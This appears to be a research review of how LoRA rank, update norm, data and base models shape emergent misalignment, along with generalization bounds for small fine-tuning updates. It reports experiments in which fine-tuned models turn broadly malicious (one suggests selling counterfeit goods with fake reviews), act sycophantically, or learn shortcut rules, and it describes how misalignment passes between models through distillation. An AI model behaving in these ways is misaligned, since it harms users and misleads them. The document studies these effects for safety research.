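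Drake and Eberstadt's conclusion that models with larger updates learned the insecure coding better is less certain. The rate of insecure code in the table rises unevenly, and it is the same at rank 32 as at rank 1. The rate also differs little between models trained on insecure and secure code. After full fine-tuning, the model trained on insecure code produced insecure code in 10.8% of cases, compared with 9.7% for the model trained on secure code. The security scores of their code were somewhat further apart, at 32.0 and 37.2 out of 100. A model that has barely learned the narrow behavior has little to generalize, so weak learning could explain part of the low misalignment after full fine-tuning.

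### A shortcut through an existing persona

Drake and Eberstadt explain the pattern with a "persona" direction in the model's activations, which they compute by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to a related model without the harmful training made 2.83% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The direction can also be found in the pretrained model's activations, so fine-tuning on insecure code did not create it.

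In their account, a low-rank adapter lacks the capacity to learn a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. The easiest way for it to fit the training data is to push the model toward the existing persona, which makes insecure code and many other kinds of harmful answers more likely. Because this push is nearly constant, it would affect every prompt. A high-rank adapter or full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn a mechanism that affects only coding.

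To test this, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the persona direction and the average change each update made to the activations on a fixed set of prompts. It fell from +0.17 at rank 1 to +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 for full fine-tuning. The rank-1 update changed the activations less overall than full fine-tuning did (a norm of 88, against 154), but more of its change was toward the persona. Only full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona, so it is not just LoRA with a very high rank. Full fine-tuning on secure code had nearly the same effect, so the reversal comes from the method in general and is not a response to insecure code.

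The loss on the training data gives more direct evidence for a shortcut. Before training, pushing the model's activations toward the persona lowered its loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning the slope was only −0.004, so pushing toward the persona no longer helped. This fits the shortcut account. But the slope for secure code was also steep before training, at −0.37, or about 70% of the slope for insecure code, and LoRA training on secure code left the model's position along the persona direction almost unchanged. Training therefore does not always use a shortcut that would lower the loss.

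Drake and Eberstadt also tested the model at eight points during full fine-tuning, to check whether the training had spread the misalignment at first and suppressed it later. Misalignment never exceeded 0.75%, even at step 11, when most answers were still prose.

#### Shrinking the norm

Rank is only one measure of an update's size, and a full fine-tuning update usually has a larger norm as well. To separate the two, Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty on the distance between the new weights θ and the original weights θ₀:

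total loss = training loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

A larger λ forces a smaller norm but leaves the rank free.

| λ | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

Reducing the norm of the update did not produce the broad misalignment seen with low-rank adapters. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the update's structure matters, rather than its norm. The evidence is thin, because the two strongest penalties also stopped the models from writing insecure code. Those models may have learned too little from the data to generalize from it. The test also used a single seed. Misalignment was near zero from the start, so the test could not show whether a smaller norm would narrow a behavior that was already broad.

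### Where the pattern does not hold

The rank effect appeared in only one size of one model family. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on the same data, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Training Google's Gemma-2-27B on insecure code raised its rate of insecure code from about 10% to 21%, but broad misalignment rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, an increase that could be due to chance.

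GPT-4o is a problem for the explanation, since full fine-tuning on insecure code did make it broadly misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to general misalignment in GPT-4o's representations, so that even a large update makes the model generally misaligned. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that distance, and the explanation can fit almost any result if we can assume whatever distance it needs.

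Differences in training could also account for some of the pattern. Each rank had only one run. In the main comparison, LoRA used a learning rate of 0.00001 and full fine-tuning used twice that. The researchers tried three learning rates and one to three passes through the data for full fine-tuning, and misalignment among coherent prose answers never rose above 1.6%. They report no such search for the adapters, so the ranks may differ partly because the same recipe suited some better than others. Coherence was lowest at rank 1, which may mean this adapter disturbed the model more in general.

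Large updates can also produce broad misbehavior. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on four kinds of harmful data. A separate model rated how openly harmful each dataset was. The last column gives the steepness of the loss along the persona direction after training.

| Training data | Rated harmfulness | Misaligned answers | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
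| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

Training on bad medical advice made more than a fifth of the model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1% for good medical advice. In this model, the choice of data made a bigger difference than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Misalignment spread less from the extreme sports data, the most openly harmful set, than from the medical and financial advice. The slope of the loss puts the four datasets in the right order, but Drake and Eberstadt call this result tentative because it rests on only four points with one run each.

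The researchers kept only the strongest directions of the update from fine-tuning on medical advice and discarded the rest. Broad misalignment rose steadily as they kept more directions, so it did not come from a low-rank part of the update. Broad behavior can therefore depend on a change spread over many directions, though it can also come from a change in one.

### Comparing ranks at the same level of learning

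A fair comparison of ranks has to account for how well each model learned the narrow behavior. A model that learned it only weakly will show little of it anywhere, even if what it learned generalizes widely. To account for this, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares how often the behavior appears inside and outside the training subject.

They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on unsafe answers to questions about medicine or extreme sports. They then counted unsafe answers on other subjects, such as cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity. Across many training settings, the two rates followed

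Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a distance from 50% in standard deviations. It turns 16% into −1, 50% into 0 and 84% into 1. The slope β measures how quickly the behavior spreads to another subject as the model learns it in the training subject. If small updates acted more narrowly, low-rank adapters would have flatter lines.

The lines were almost the same. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the team trained adapters of eight ranks from 1 to 256 and compared them with full fine-tuning. The slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13 in each of five other subjects. If a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of questions in its training subject and 50% in another, raising the slope by 0.13 and changing nothing else about the line would raise the 50% to about 55%. Weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training, made no more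 difference than rank did.

Other settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training, mostly moved models along the same line. Gentler settings made models less unsafe in other subjects, mainly because the models had learned less in the training subject. Two models can therefore misbehave by very different amounts in other subjects even though the behavior generalizes equally well in both.

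This is stronger evidence about update size than the insecure-code experiment because it controls for learning and covers a wide range of learning rates. It also tests adapters trained on bad medical advice, which Drake and Eberstadt did not. The two studies are consistent, since Drake and Eberstadt also found no rank effect in the 14-billion-parameter model. Low rank may broaden behavior only in larger models, or only when the training data are as far from the test questions as code is from everyday advice. Measuring the same slopes in the 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code would help decide between these explanations.

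These results are limited because the detailed comparison of ranks covers only one model, and the test subjects all involve giving advice, as the training data do. The relationship also varied somewhat between models. Predictions of one model's unsafe answers from the lines for the other four explained a median of 67% of the variation. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models to be sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with whatever the user claimed, even when it was wrong. The sycophancy was about as common in other subjects as in the training subject.

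### Changing the reach without changing the rank

If size determined reach, reach should stay the same when size does. Several experiments found otherwise.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers and varied where in the network those layers were. For unsafe advice, the slope generally fell as the trained layers moved from the beginning of the network to the end. For models trained on medicine and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The slope was lower for the last three layers than for the first three in all ten pairs of subjects.

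Restricting the update could either broaden or narrow the behavior compared with training the whole network. When OLMo-3-7B was trained on medical data and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 0.82 for training the whole network, 1.15 for training only the first three layers, and 0.69 for training only the last three. The location of the change mattered more than its rank, for reasons that are unclear. Steering vectors caused the most unsafe answers when added in the middle layers, so the layers where steering works best are not the ones where training generalizes most. For sycophancy, it hardly mattered which layers were trained.

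#### Pruning before fine-tuning

Orgad and colleagues changed the starting model instead of the update. They fine-tuned a model on one kind of harmful advice and collected its answers on that subject. They then used their pruning method to find the weights that supported these answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They set those weights to zero in the original model and fine-tuned the pruned model on the same harmful advice.

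The pruned models still learned the harmful advice. They and the unpruned models received nearly the same high scores on a 0-to-10 scale of how strongly an answer showed the trained behavior. These scores came from the same prompts used to identify the pruned weights, where pruning should have interfered most. But the pruned models gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. For example, when asked how to make a quick buck, an unpruned model trained on extreme-sports advice suggested selling counterfeit goods with false reviews, while the pruned model suggested buying goods cheaply and reselling them online.

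The reduction held for all three models and all three training subjects. In most cases, zeroing the weights found with one kind of advice also reduced the spread from another. Zeroing random weights of similar magnitude had no such effect. Since pruning for harmful compliance had protected the models only occasionally, answering harmful requests and giving harmful answers to innocent questions seem to depend on different weights. The method selected at most 0.01% of the weights in the Llama model, and at most 0.002% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

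This result supports part of Drake and Eberstadt's account, because it shows that the spread depends on something already present in the model before the harmful training. If fine-tuning can no longer use it, the model still learns the narrow behavior in another way. The pruning sometimes damaged other abilities. For example, pruning for extreme sports clearly lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's scores on programming tests. But a general loss of ability seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since the models still learned the harmful advice.

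#### Blocking the shortcut or reframing the data

Drake and Eberstadt also removed the persona direction from the activations during rank-32 LoRA training on insecure code, then restored it for testing. Misaligned answers fell to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead. The models still wrote insecure code at similar rates, 8.0% and 10.4%.

Rewording the training prompts to present the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for reduced misaligned answers even more, from 4.75% to zero. The rank and the code stayed the same. The insecure share of the model's coherent code also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%, so part of the drop in misaligned answers may reflect weaker learning. But the new prompts also gave a reason for the insecure code that did not require general malice.

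Blocking a direction does not always narrow the behavior. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, steering away from the persona during training raised misaligned answers from 24% to 50%. The increase appeared with all three random seeds, and steering with random directions did not produce it. Drake and Eberstadt think that training compensated by pushing harder toward the persona, and that this extra push remained after the steering stopped.

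### Disputes over emergent misalignment

The usefulness of these experiments depends on how well emergent misalignment is understood, and researchers disagree about how robust the effect is and what causes it. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice, using either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the network. At both ranks, the risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, and about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse it. The model then stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed.

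Much of this result was an artifact of answer length, since the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, the rapid and lasting recovery largely disappeared, and retraining on risky answers made the model misaligned again. No change in the adapters' direction consistently matched the changes in behavior. These results are compatible with narrow training having broad effects, but they show that surface features of the data can strongly affect both misalignment and recovery. They cannot show whether rank 1 or rank 32 spreads misalignment further, because the two setups also differed in learning rate, scaling and the parts of the network they changed.

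#### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads most to prompts that the model already represents in much the same way as the training data. For each of 822 prompts, they recorded the original model's activations x and compared them with the average activations μ on the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cos(x, μ)

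They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. In all 12 combinations of model and training data, prompts farther from the training data tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts harmfulness, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relationship was strongest. Even so, it shows that researchers can partly predict, before training, how far a behavior will spread.

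On this view, how broadly a behavior generalizes depends on the data and the original model, not on the size of the update. The researchers also tested the format of the data by rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Data in the form of advice, which is closer to the test questions, caused more misalignment, and changing the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. This may help explain why the behavior learned from insecure code generalized so little after full fine-tuning in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment.

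However, distance cannot explain their rank results. The model, training data and test questions were the same at every rank, so the distances were too, yet misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3%. Li and colleagues' measure predicts which prompts are most affected, but something else must determine how strongly the misalignment spreads overall.

Li and colleagues also reject the idea of a general evil persona. In OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3%.

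Drake and Eberstadt's findings are closer to this than their language of a single persona suggests. After correcting for the directions that all activations tend to share, they found an overlap of 0.27 between the directions for code and medical advice, and much less between most other pairs. They describe the persona as a set of partly related directions. The shortcut account can still hold, because an adapter needs only some existing direction that makes its training data more likely, but it becomes harder to predict what other behavior the shortcut will produce.

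#### Tasks, topics and training methods

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, kept the adapter rank fixed and varied the data. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing), and trained a model on harmful answers for each of the 12 combinations. Misalignment usually spread most to prompts with the same task, while the topic made less difference. For example, a model that learned to give harmful medical tutoring was more likely to give harmful financial tutoring than to write harmful summaries of medical texts.

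Training data can cover a narrow topic but involve a task, such as giving advice, that applies to almost any topic. The eight standard questions mostly invite advice or opinions, so they may make advice-trained models look especially broad and code-trained models look especially narrow.

Askin and colleagues found that the training method also affects how much misalignment a student model acquires from its teacher. They trained initially aligned students on harmless prompts, using misaligned models as teachers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only supplies probabilities for the words the student chose. This passed on more misalignment than SFT on the teacher's answers did, although the student never saw the teacher's text. Changing the prompts also changed the amount of misalignment, but the teacher determined which topics and tasks were most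 affected.

They also found that training a misaligned model on good answers for almost any one of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero everywhere. Rao and colleagues' results are a reason not to draw strong conclusions from rapid repairs, but if this finding holds, it is another case of behavior that is broad and easy to undo.

### Rank and desirable behavior

All of these experiments concern behavior that developers want to prevent. It is much less certain whether rank affects how broadly desirable behavior generalizes. The best evidence is on refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank-1 adapters made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did.

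However, the training and test sets both consisted of plainly harmful requests, and LoRA training ran for up to ten passes through the data, compared with five for full fine-tuning. The result shows that refusal of ordinary harmful requests does not need a high-rank update, but it leaves open whether a higher rank would make refusal generalize more broadly.

No published study seems to have varied the rank while training a desirable character trait, such as honesty, and then measured how far the trait spread. The sycophancy experiments come closest, since sycophancy is also a general manner of responding, but it may spread unusually easily because agreeing with the user requires no knowledge of the subject. Mukherjee and colleagues' method would work well for refusal. Researchers could train models to refuse a few kinds of harm at different ranks, tuning the learning rate for each rank. They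 could then take models that refuse the trained kinds equally often and compare how often they refuse other kinds of harm, in other languages and under jailbreaks.

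## What theory says about small updates and generalization

Learning theory gives a reason to expect small updates to generalize better than large ones. If a thousand people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, one of them will probably get all ten right by luck, and that person will have no better chance than anyone else on the next ten. If only one person guesses and gets all ten right, luck is a much less likely explanation. Similarly, limiting training to small updates leaves fewer possible updates, so it is less likely that one of them fits the training examples by luck and fails on new ones.

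### The compression bound

The compression bound makes this idea exact. Suppose k bits are enough to specify any update that training could produce, for someone who already has the base model. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

where n is the number of training examples and the true error is the error rate on new examples from the same source. The proof takes three steps:

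1. Pick one update before looking at the data. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
2. There are at most 2^k possible updates, so the probability that this happens to any of them is at most 2^k · e^(−2nε²).
3. Set this probability equal to δ and solve for ε. The solution is the square root in the formula.

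Because the bound covers all the possible updates at once, it holds for whichever one training selects, by whatever method.

The table shows the formula's results for 7,500 math problems, about the size of GSM8K's training set, at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and 16 bits per trained parameter. The two smaller updates match sizes that Morris and colleagues trained with TinyLoRA, and the largest is a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model.

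| Trained parameters | Bits | Largest gap between training error and true error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 208 | 0.10 |
| 120 | 1,920 | 0.30 |
| 3 million | 48 million | 47 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the last row gives no useful bound. With this many problems, the formula stops guaranteeing anything at about 21,600 bits, or 1,350 parameters.

A large gap in the table does not predict poor generalization, because the bound gives only a worst case, which is often far from the actual result. Suppose the model with 13 trained parameters solved 91% of its training problems and the model with 120 solved 95%, the same as their reported test scores. The bound would guarantee at least 81% on new problems for the first model and only 65% for the second, although the second did better on the actual test.

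The bound depends on the number of bits, k, and the number of parameters matters only because it limits k. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a more flexible version that replaces k ln 2 with ln(1/P), where P is a weight that researchers assign to each possible model in advance. Under this version, a model with millions of parameters can have a strong guarantee if it compresses to a small file. Wilson cites one with a guaranteed error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test.

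The guarantee holds only if researchers fix the base model and the coding scheme independently of the n examples, because the first step of the proof assumes this independence. The guarantee therefore does not apply when a benchmark has leaked into pretraining. This is a practical concern for the 13-parameter result, because Qwen's pretraining data is suspected of such leakage.

### Guarantees for fine-tuned language models

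Researchers were measuring fine-tuning in this way before LoRA existed. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wrote the fine-tuned weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, P is a fixed random projection and z is a list of d numbers, the only ones they trained. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, an early language model, it was 207 for judging whether two sentences mean the same and 774 for judging whether two questions do.

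Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the intrinsic dimension as the length of a task's description, given the pretrained model. It fell steadily during pretraining and tended to be lower in larger models. Lower values were also associated with smaller gaps between training and test performance. For models trained in this restricted way, they derived an upper bound on the gap that grows in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the intrinsic dimension and n is the number of training examples.

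That bound's usefulness depends heavily on the amount of data. At 16 bits per number, the compression formula gives a gap of about 0.11 for the question task, which had about 363,000 training examples, and 0.56 for the sentence task, which had about 3,700. A gap of 0.56 is useless for a yes-or-no judgment, since random guessing is wrong only half the time.

In July 2026, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gave the first useful guarantees of this kind for billion-parameter models trained with RL. The researchers trained a rank-64 adapter for Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary RL, then used this model to teach a student whose TinyLoRA update had only 3,984 parameters. They rounded each parameter to one of five values and compressed the result. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on this final update, so using the larger adapter during training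 did not weaken the guarantee.

The last column of the table applies the simple formula to their figures.

| Subject | Training tasks | Compressed update, bits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 points |

The published gaps are somewhat larger, at 6 to 11 points, because they also account for randomness in the sampled answers and for measuring accuracy on only part of the training data. The guaranteed accuracy was still 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter for the same model was too large to give a useful guarantee.

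The students with these guarantees kept only 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The base model also may not have been independent of the training data. Much of that data comes from public collections older than Qwen3.5, which came out in February 2026, so the model may have seen some of the problems in pretraining.

Another way to measure the information in an update is by how quickly the model learns. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, train a network on successive blocks of data and count the bits needed to encode each new block's labels with the network trained on the earlier blocks. They then subtract the bits that the final network needs for the same labels. The difference is the number of extra bits needed because the network was still learning. They prove that, under certain conditions, this difference bounds the description length of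 the trained network. In image classifiers, it had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. This supports the link between information and generalization without counting parameters, but the evidence does not yet extend to fine-tuned language models.

### New examples and unfamiliar situations

All of these guarantees cover only new examples from the same source as the training data. For a model trained to refuse harmful requests in English, the bound could limit how often the model fails on similar English requests, but it wouldn't apply to requests in Yoruba or requests that use a jailbreak. The theory therefore contradicts the idea that small updates merely memorize their training examples, but it doesn't show that small updates generalize broadly.

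The July 2026 study includes a theorem for other subjects, but it requires graded examples from the new subject. Those examples were not used to choose the update, so the formula does not include the update's size. With 4,096 test problems, the guaranteed accuracy is about 2 points below the measured accuracy however many parameters the update has, and this gap is just the statistical error of an ordinary test.

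The researchers ran such tests on all 12 pairs of different subjects. In nine, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy, so these tiny updates often helped outside their training subject. Size did not predict where they helped. The mathematics and database updates were almost equally long, but the mathematics update helped in all three other subjects, while with the database update, the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was 4 points below the base model's measured accuracy.

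The largest gain, 25.9 points, came from applying the mathematics update to general knowledge. Both subjects required answers in a box, so some of that gain may be due to the format rather than better reasoning.

Theory also shows why a model can have a good guarantee on familiar examples and still fail elsewhere. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of solving a problem that contains smaller subproblems. An ordinary reasoning model works from everything it has written so far, while a recursive model works only from the current subproblem. If the answer to an inner subproblem happens to equal the final answer in the training data, the ordinary model can learn to copy that number, which is a shorter rule than doing the calculation.

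Copying and calculating both fit the training data, and the bound gives copying at least as good a guarantee because it is the shorter rule. The two rules give different answers only on problems where the coincidence fails. In experiments, the ordinary model failed on problems only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate on much longer ones. The copying rule affects every problem, so it is broad in one sense, but the ability that training was supposed to produce works only on a narrow range of problems.

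### When the broader rule is shorter

A different argument based on description length suggests that small updates may favor broad behavior in unfamiliar situations. "Always do X" can be a shorter rule than "do X only under condition C", because the second rule must also specify C. An update that can store little information might therefore encode the rule without the condition, even if every training example satisfied C.

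The amount and variety of the data matter too. A learner that looks for the shortest overall description minimizes

bits for the rule + N × average bits per example left unexplained by the rule

where N is the number of examples. Suppose condition C costs 200 bits and improves predictions by 0.1 bits per example on average. The conditional rule then gives a shorter total description only after 2,000 examples. If C is true in every training example, adding it improves no predictions, so the broad rule stays shorter however large the dataset grows. The insecure-code data used to produce emergent misalignment are like this. They contain no ordinary conversations in which harmful answers would be wrong, so nothing in them rewards limiting the harm to code.

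*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) tested this trade-off in small image networks trained to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. Besides its shape, each digit had a color and a small pixel pattern that helped predict the answer in the training data. Color was easy to learn, while the patterns were harder because the network had to memorize each one.

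The researchers estimated the description length of each rule from how quickly a network learned it, then predicted how much data would make a network switch from one cue to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In one setup, a preference for short rules protected broad generalization. Networks with a moderate amount of data relied on the digit's shape, which works everywhere, but with more data they switched to the patterns, which may fail in a new setting. Adding more patterns to memorize delayed the switch.

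In another setup, the preference for short rules instead led networks trained on little data to rely on color, a simple cue that fails when the relationship between color and digit changes. They needed more data to learn to use shape. So a short rule may be the intended one or a shortcut.

A test in language models did not support the idea that they prefer shorter rules in proportion to the rules' length. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models with up to 86 million parameters on text that contained both correct arithmetic and a consistent false rule. The false rule added a number from a fixed table to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and left the other steps correct, so a longer table meant a longer rule. If the models had this preference, they should have favored correct answers more strongly as the table grew.

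A model that has not learned the table spreads its probability over many false answers, so it gives each one a low probability. This explains, without any preference for short rules, why the effect seemed to grow when the researchers compared the correct answer with the single false answer in the training text.

Neither experiment limited the size of a fine-tuning update. Drake and Eberstadt came closest when they compared adapters of different ranks trained on insecure code. The lowest rank produced the broadest misbehavior, but only in one size of one model family. A shortage of bits is unlikely to explain this result, because a rank-1 adapter spread across a large model has millions of parameters, enough to store a great many conditions. If low rank did favor the broad rule, the more likely reason is that training found that rule more easily.

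### How the base model changes the length of a rule

The description-length argument is hard to test because a rule's length depends on what the base model already represents. If the model already represents malice, "give malicious answers" may take very few bits, while "write insecure code but behave well otherwise" takes more. But if the model also has a convenient representation of the difference between code and conversation, limiting the bad behavior to code might add very few bits. The argument can therefore be made to fit either broad or narrow generalization after the fact, and it yields a prediction only if someone measures the two lengths beforehand.

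Program length is one way to measure updates. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reformulated the superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about short programs and compared models at different stages of training. On the GSM8K word problems, their best programs scored 1.1% with an untrained 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 67.6% with the pretrained one, which needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach that score. After post-training, extending programs beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score.

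Post-training thus shortened the description of the same task by a factor of hundreds. This may be partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems. The effect also varies between pretrained models. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving until the program reached about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes.

Returns diminished quickly with program length for OLMo's 32-billion-parameter model. The 4,358-bit program that raised its score to 72.2% accounted for most of the improvement. A program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long, reached 78.4%, and still longer ones brought no substantial improvement. Outside mathematics, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations.

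The shortest programs contained a compressed prompt, the medium-length ones contained compressed training examples, and the longest contained the weights of an adapter.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a related measure to distinguish bringing out an ability the model already has, which takes few bits, from teaching it a new one, which takes many. Pretraining on related tasks can turn a task that requires a new ability into one that uses an existing ability, and can change the adapter capacity the task needs by more than a factor of ten. A small update is therefore as much evidence about the base model as about the behavior.

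Researchers could test the description-length argument by comparing program lengths for a broad and a narrow version of the same behavior, such as giving bad advice on everything and giving it only on medicine. They could look for the shortest program that produces each version in several base models, then check whether ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice generalizes most broadly in the models where the broad version's program is shortest relative to the narrow version's.

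### Rank and the size of the change in behavior

One theoretical result does connect a smaller update to a smaller effect. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, prove that an adapter's rank limits the KL divergence of the new output probabilities from the old. (GRPO is a common RL method for reasoning models.) Leaving out a small error term, the limit is

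KL ≤ μ · e^μ, with μ = √(r·q) · (‖A₀‖ · ‖ΔB‖ + ‖B₀‖ · ‖ΔA‖)

where r is the rank and q the number of inputs to the layer. A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's two matrices before training, and ΔA and ΔB are the changes to them. Here ‖·‖ is the strength of a matrix along its strongest direction. If everything else stays the same, a higher rank raises the limit and so allows a larger change in behavior.

The proof covers a single-layer network that makes yes-or-no predictions, and holds only for small changes. It also assumes that both adapter matrices start with random values, whereas LoRA normally starts one of them at zero. Rottman and colleagues present the result as a source of intuition, not as a prediction for real language models.

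Another version of the limit replaces the matrix norms with known quantities and depends only weakly on rank. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the quantity that replaces μ grows by only about a third between rank 1 and rank 128. The limit on KL divergence barely depends on rank when this quantity is small, and is too loose to be useful when it is large.

The experiments show a clearer relationship between rank and KL divergence. The researchers trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps, at ranks from 4 to 128. KL divergence rose with rank in all three families, and was about ten times as high at ranks 64 and above as at ranks 16 and below. Accuracy hardly changed with rank. For example, the Qwen model trained without a KL penalty scored 76.0% on GSM8K at rank 4 and 77.6% at rank 128.

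In the Gemma model, a rank-16 adapter also kept KL divergence about ten times lower than full fine-tuning. That comparison may exaggerate the effect of rank. The fixed settings suggest that both methods used the same learning rate. If so, LoRA's rate was lower relative to its best rate, which is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Each setting also had only one run.

If the relationship holds in larger models, low rank could limit side effects, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. But an average KL divergence does not show how the change is spread across prompts. Suppose a model shows some behavior in 1% of its answers to every prompt. The table compares two changes to this rate that have the same average KL divergence.

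| Change | Prompts affected | Frequency on those prompts | Average KL divergence | Frequency over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | All | 1% to 5% | 0.06 bits | 5% |
| Narrow | 1 in 110 | 1% to 100% | 0.06 bits | 1.9% |

The broad change adds more of the behavior overall because KL divergence grows slowly at first and then faster as the probabilities move further from their original values. If the behavior was equally common on all prompts beforehand, a given increase in its overall frequency produces the lowest average KL divergence when it is spread evenly over them. A cap on that average therefore limits the total change in behavior, but it allows a larger total when the change is small on every prompt than when it is large on a few.
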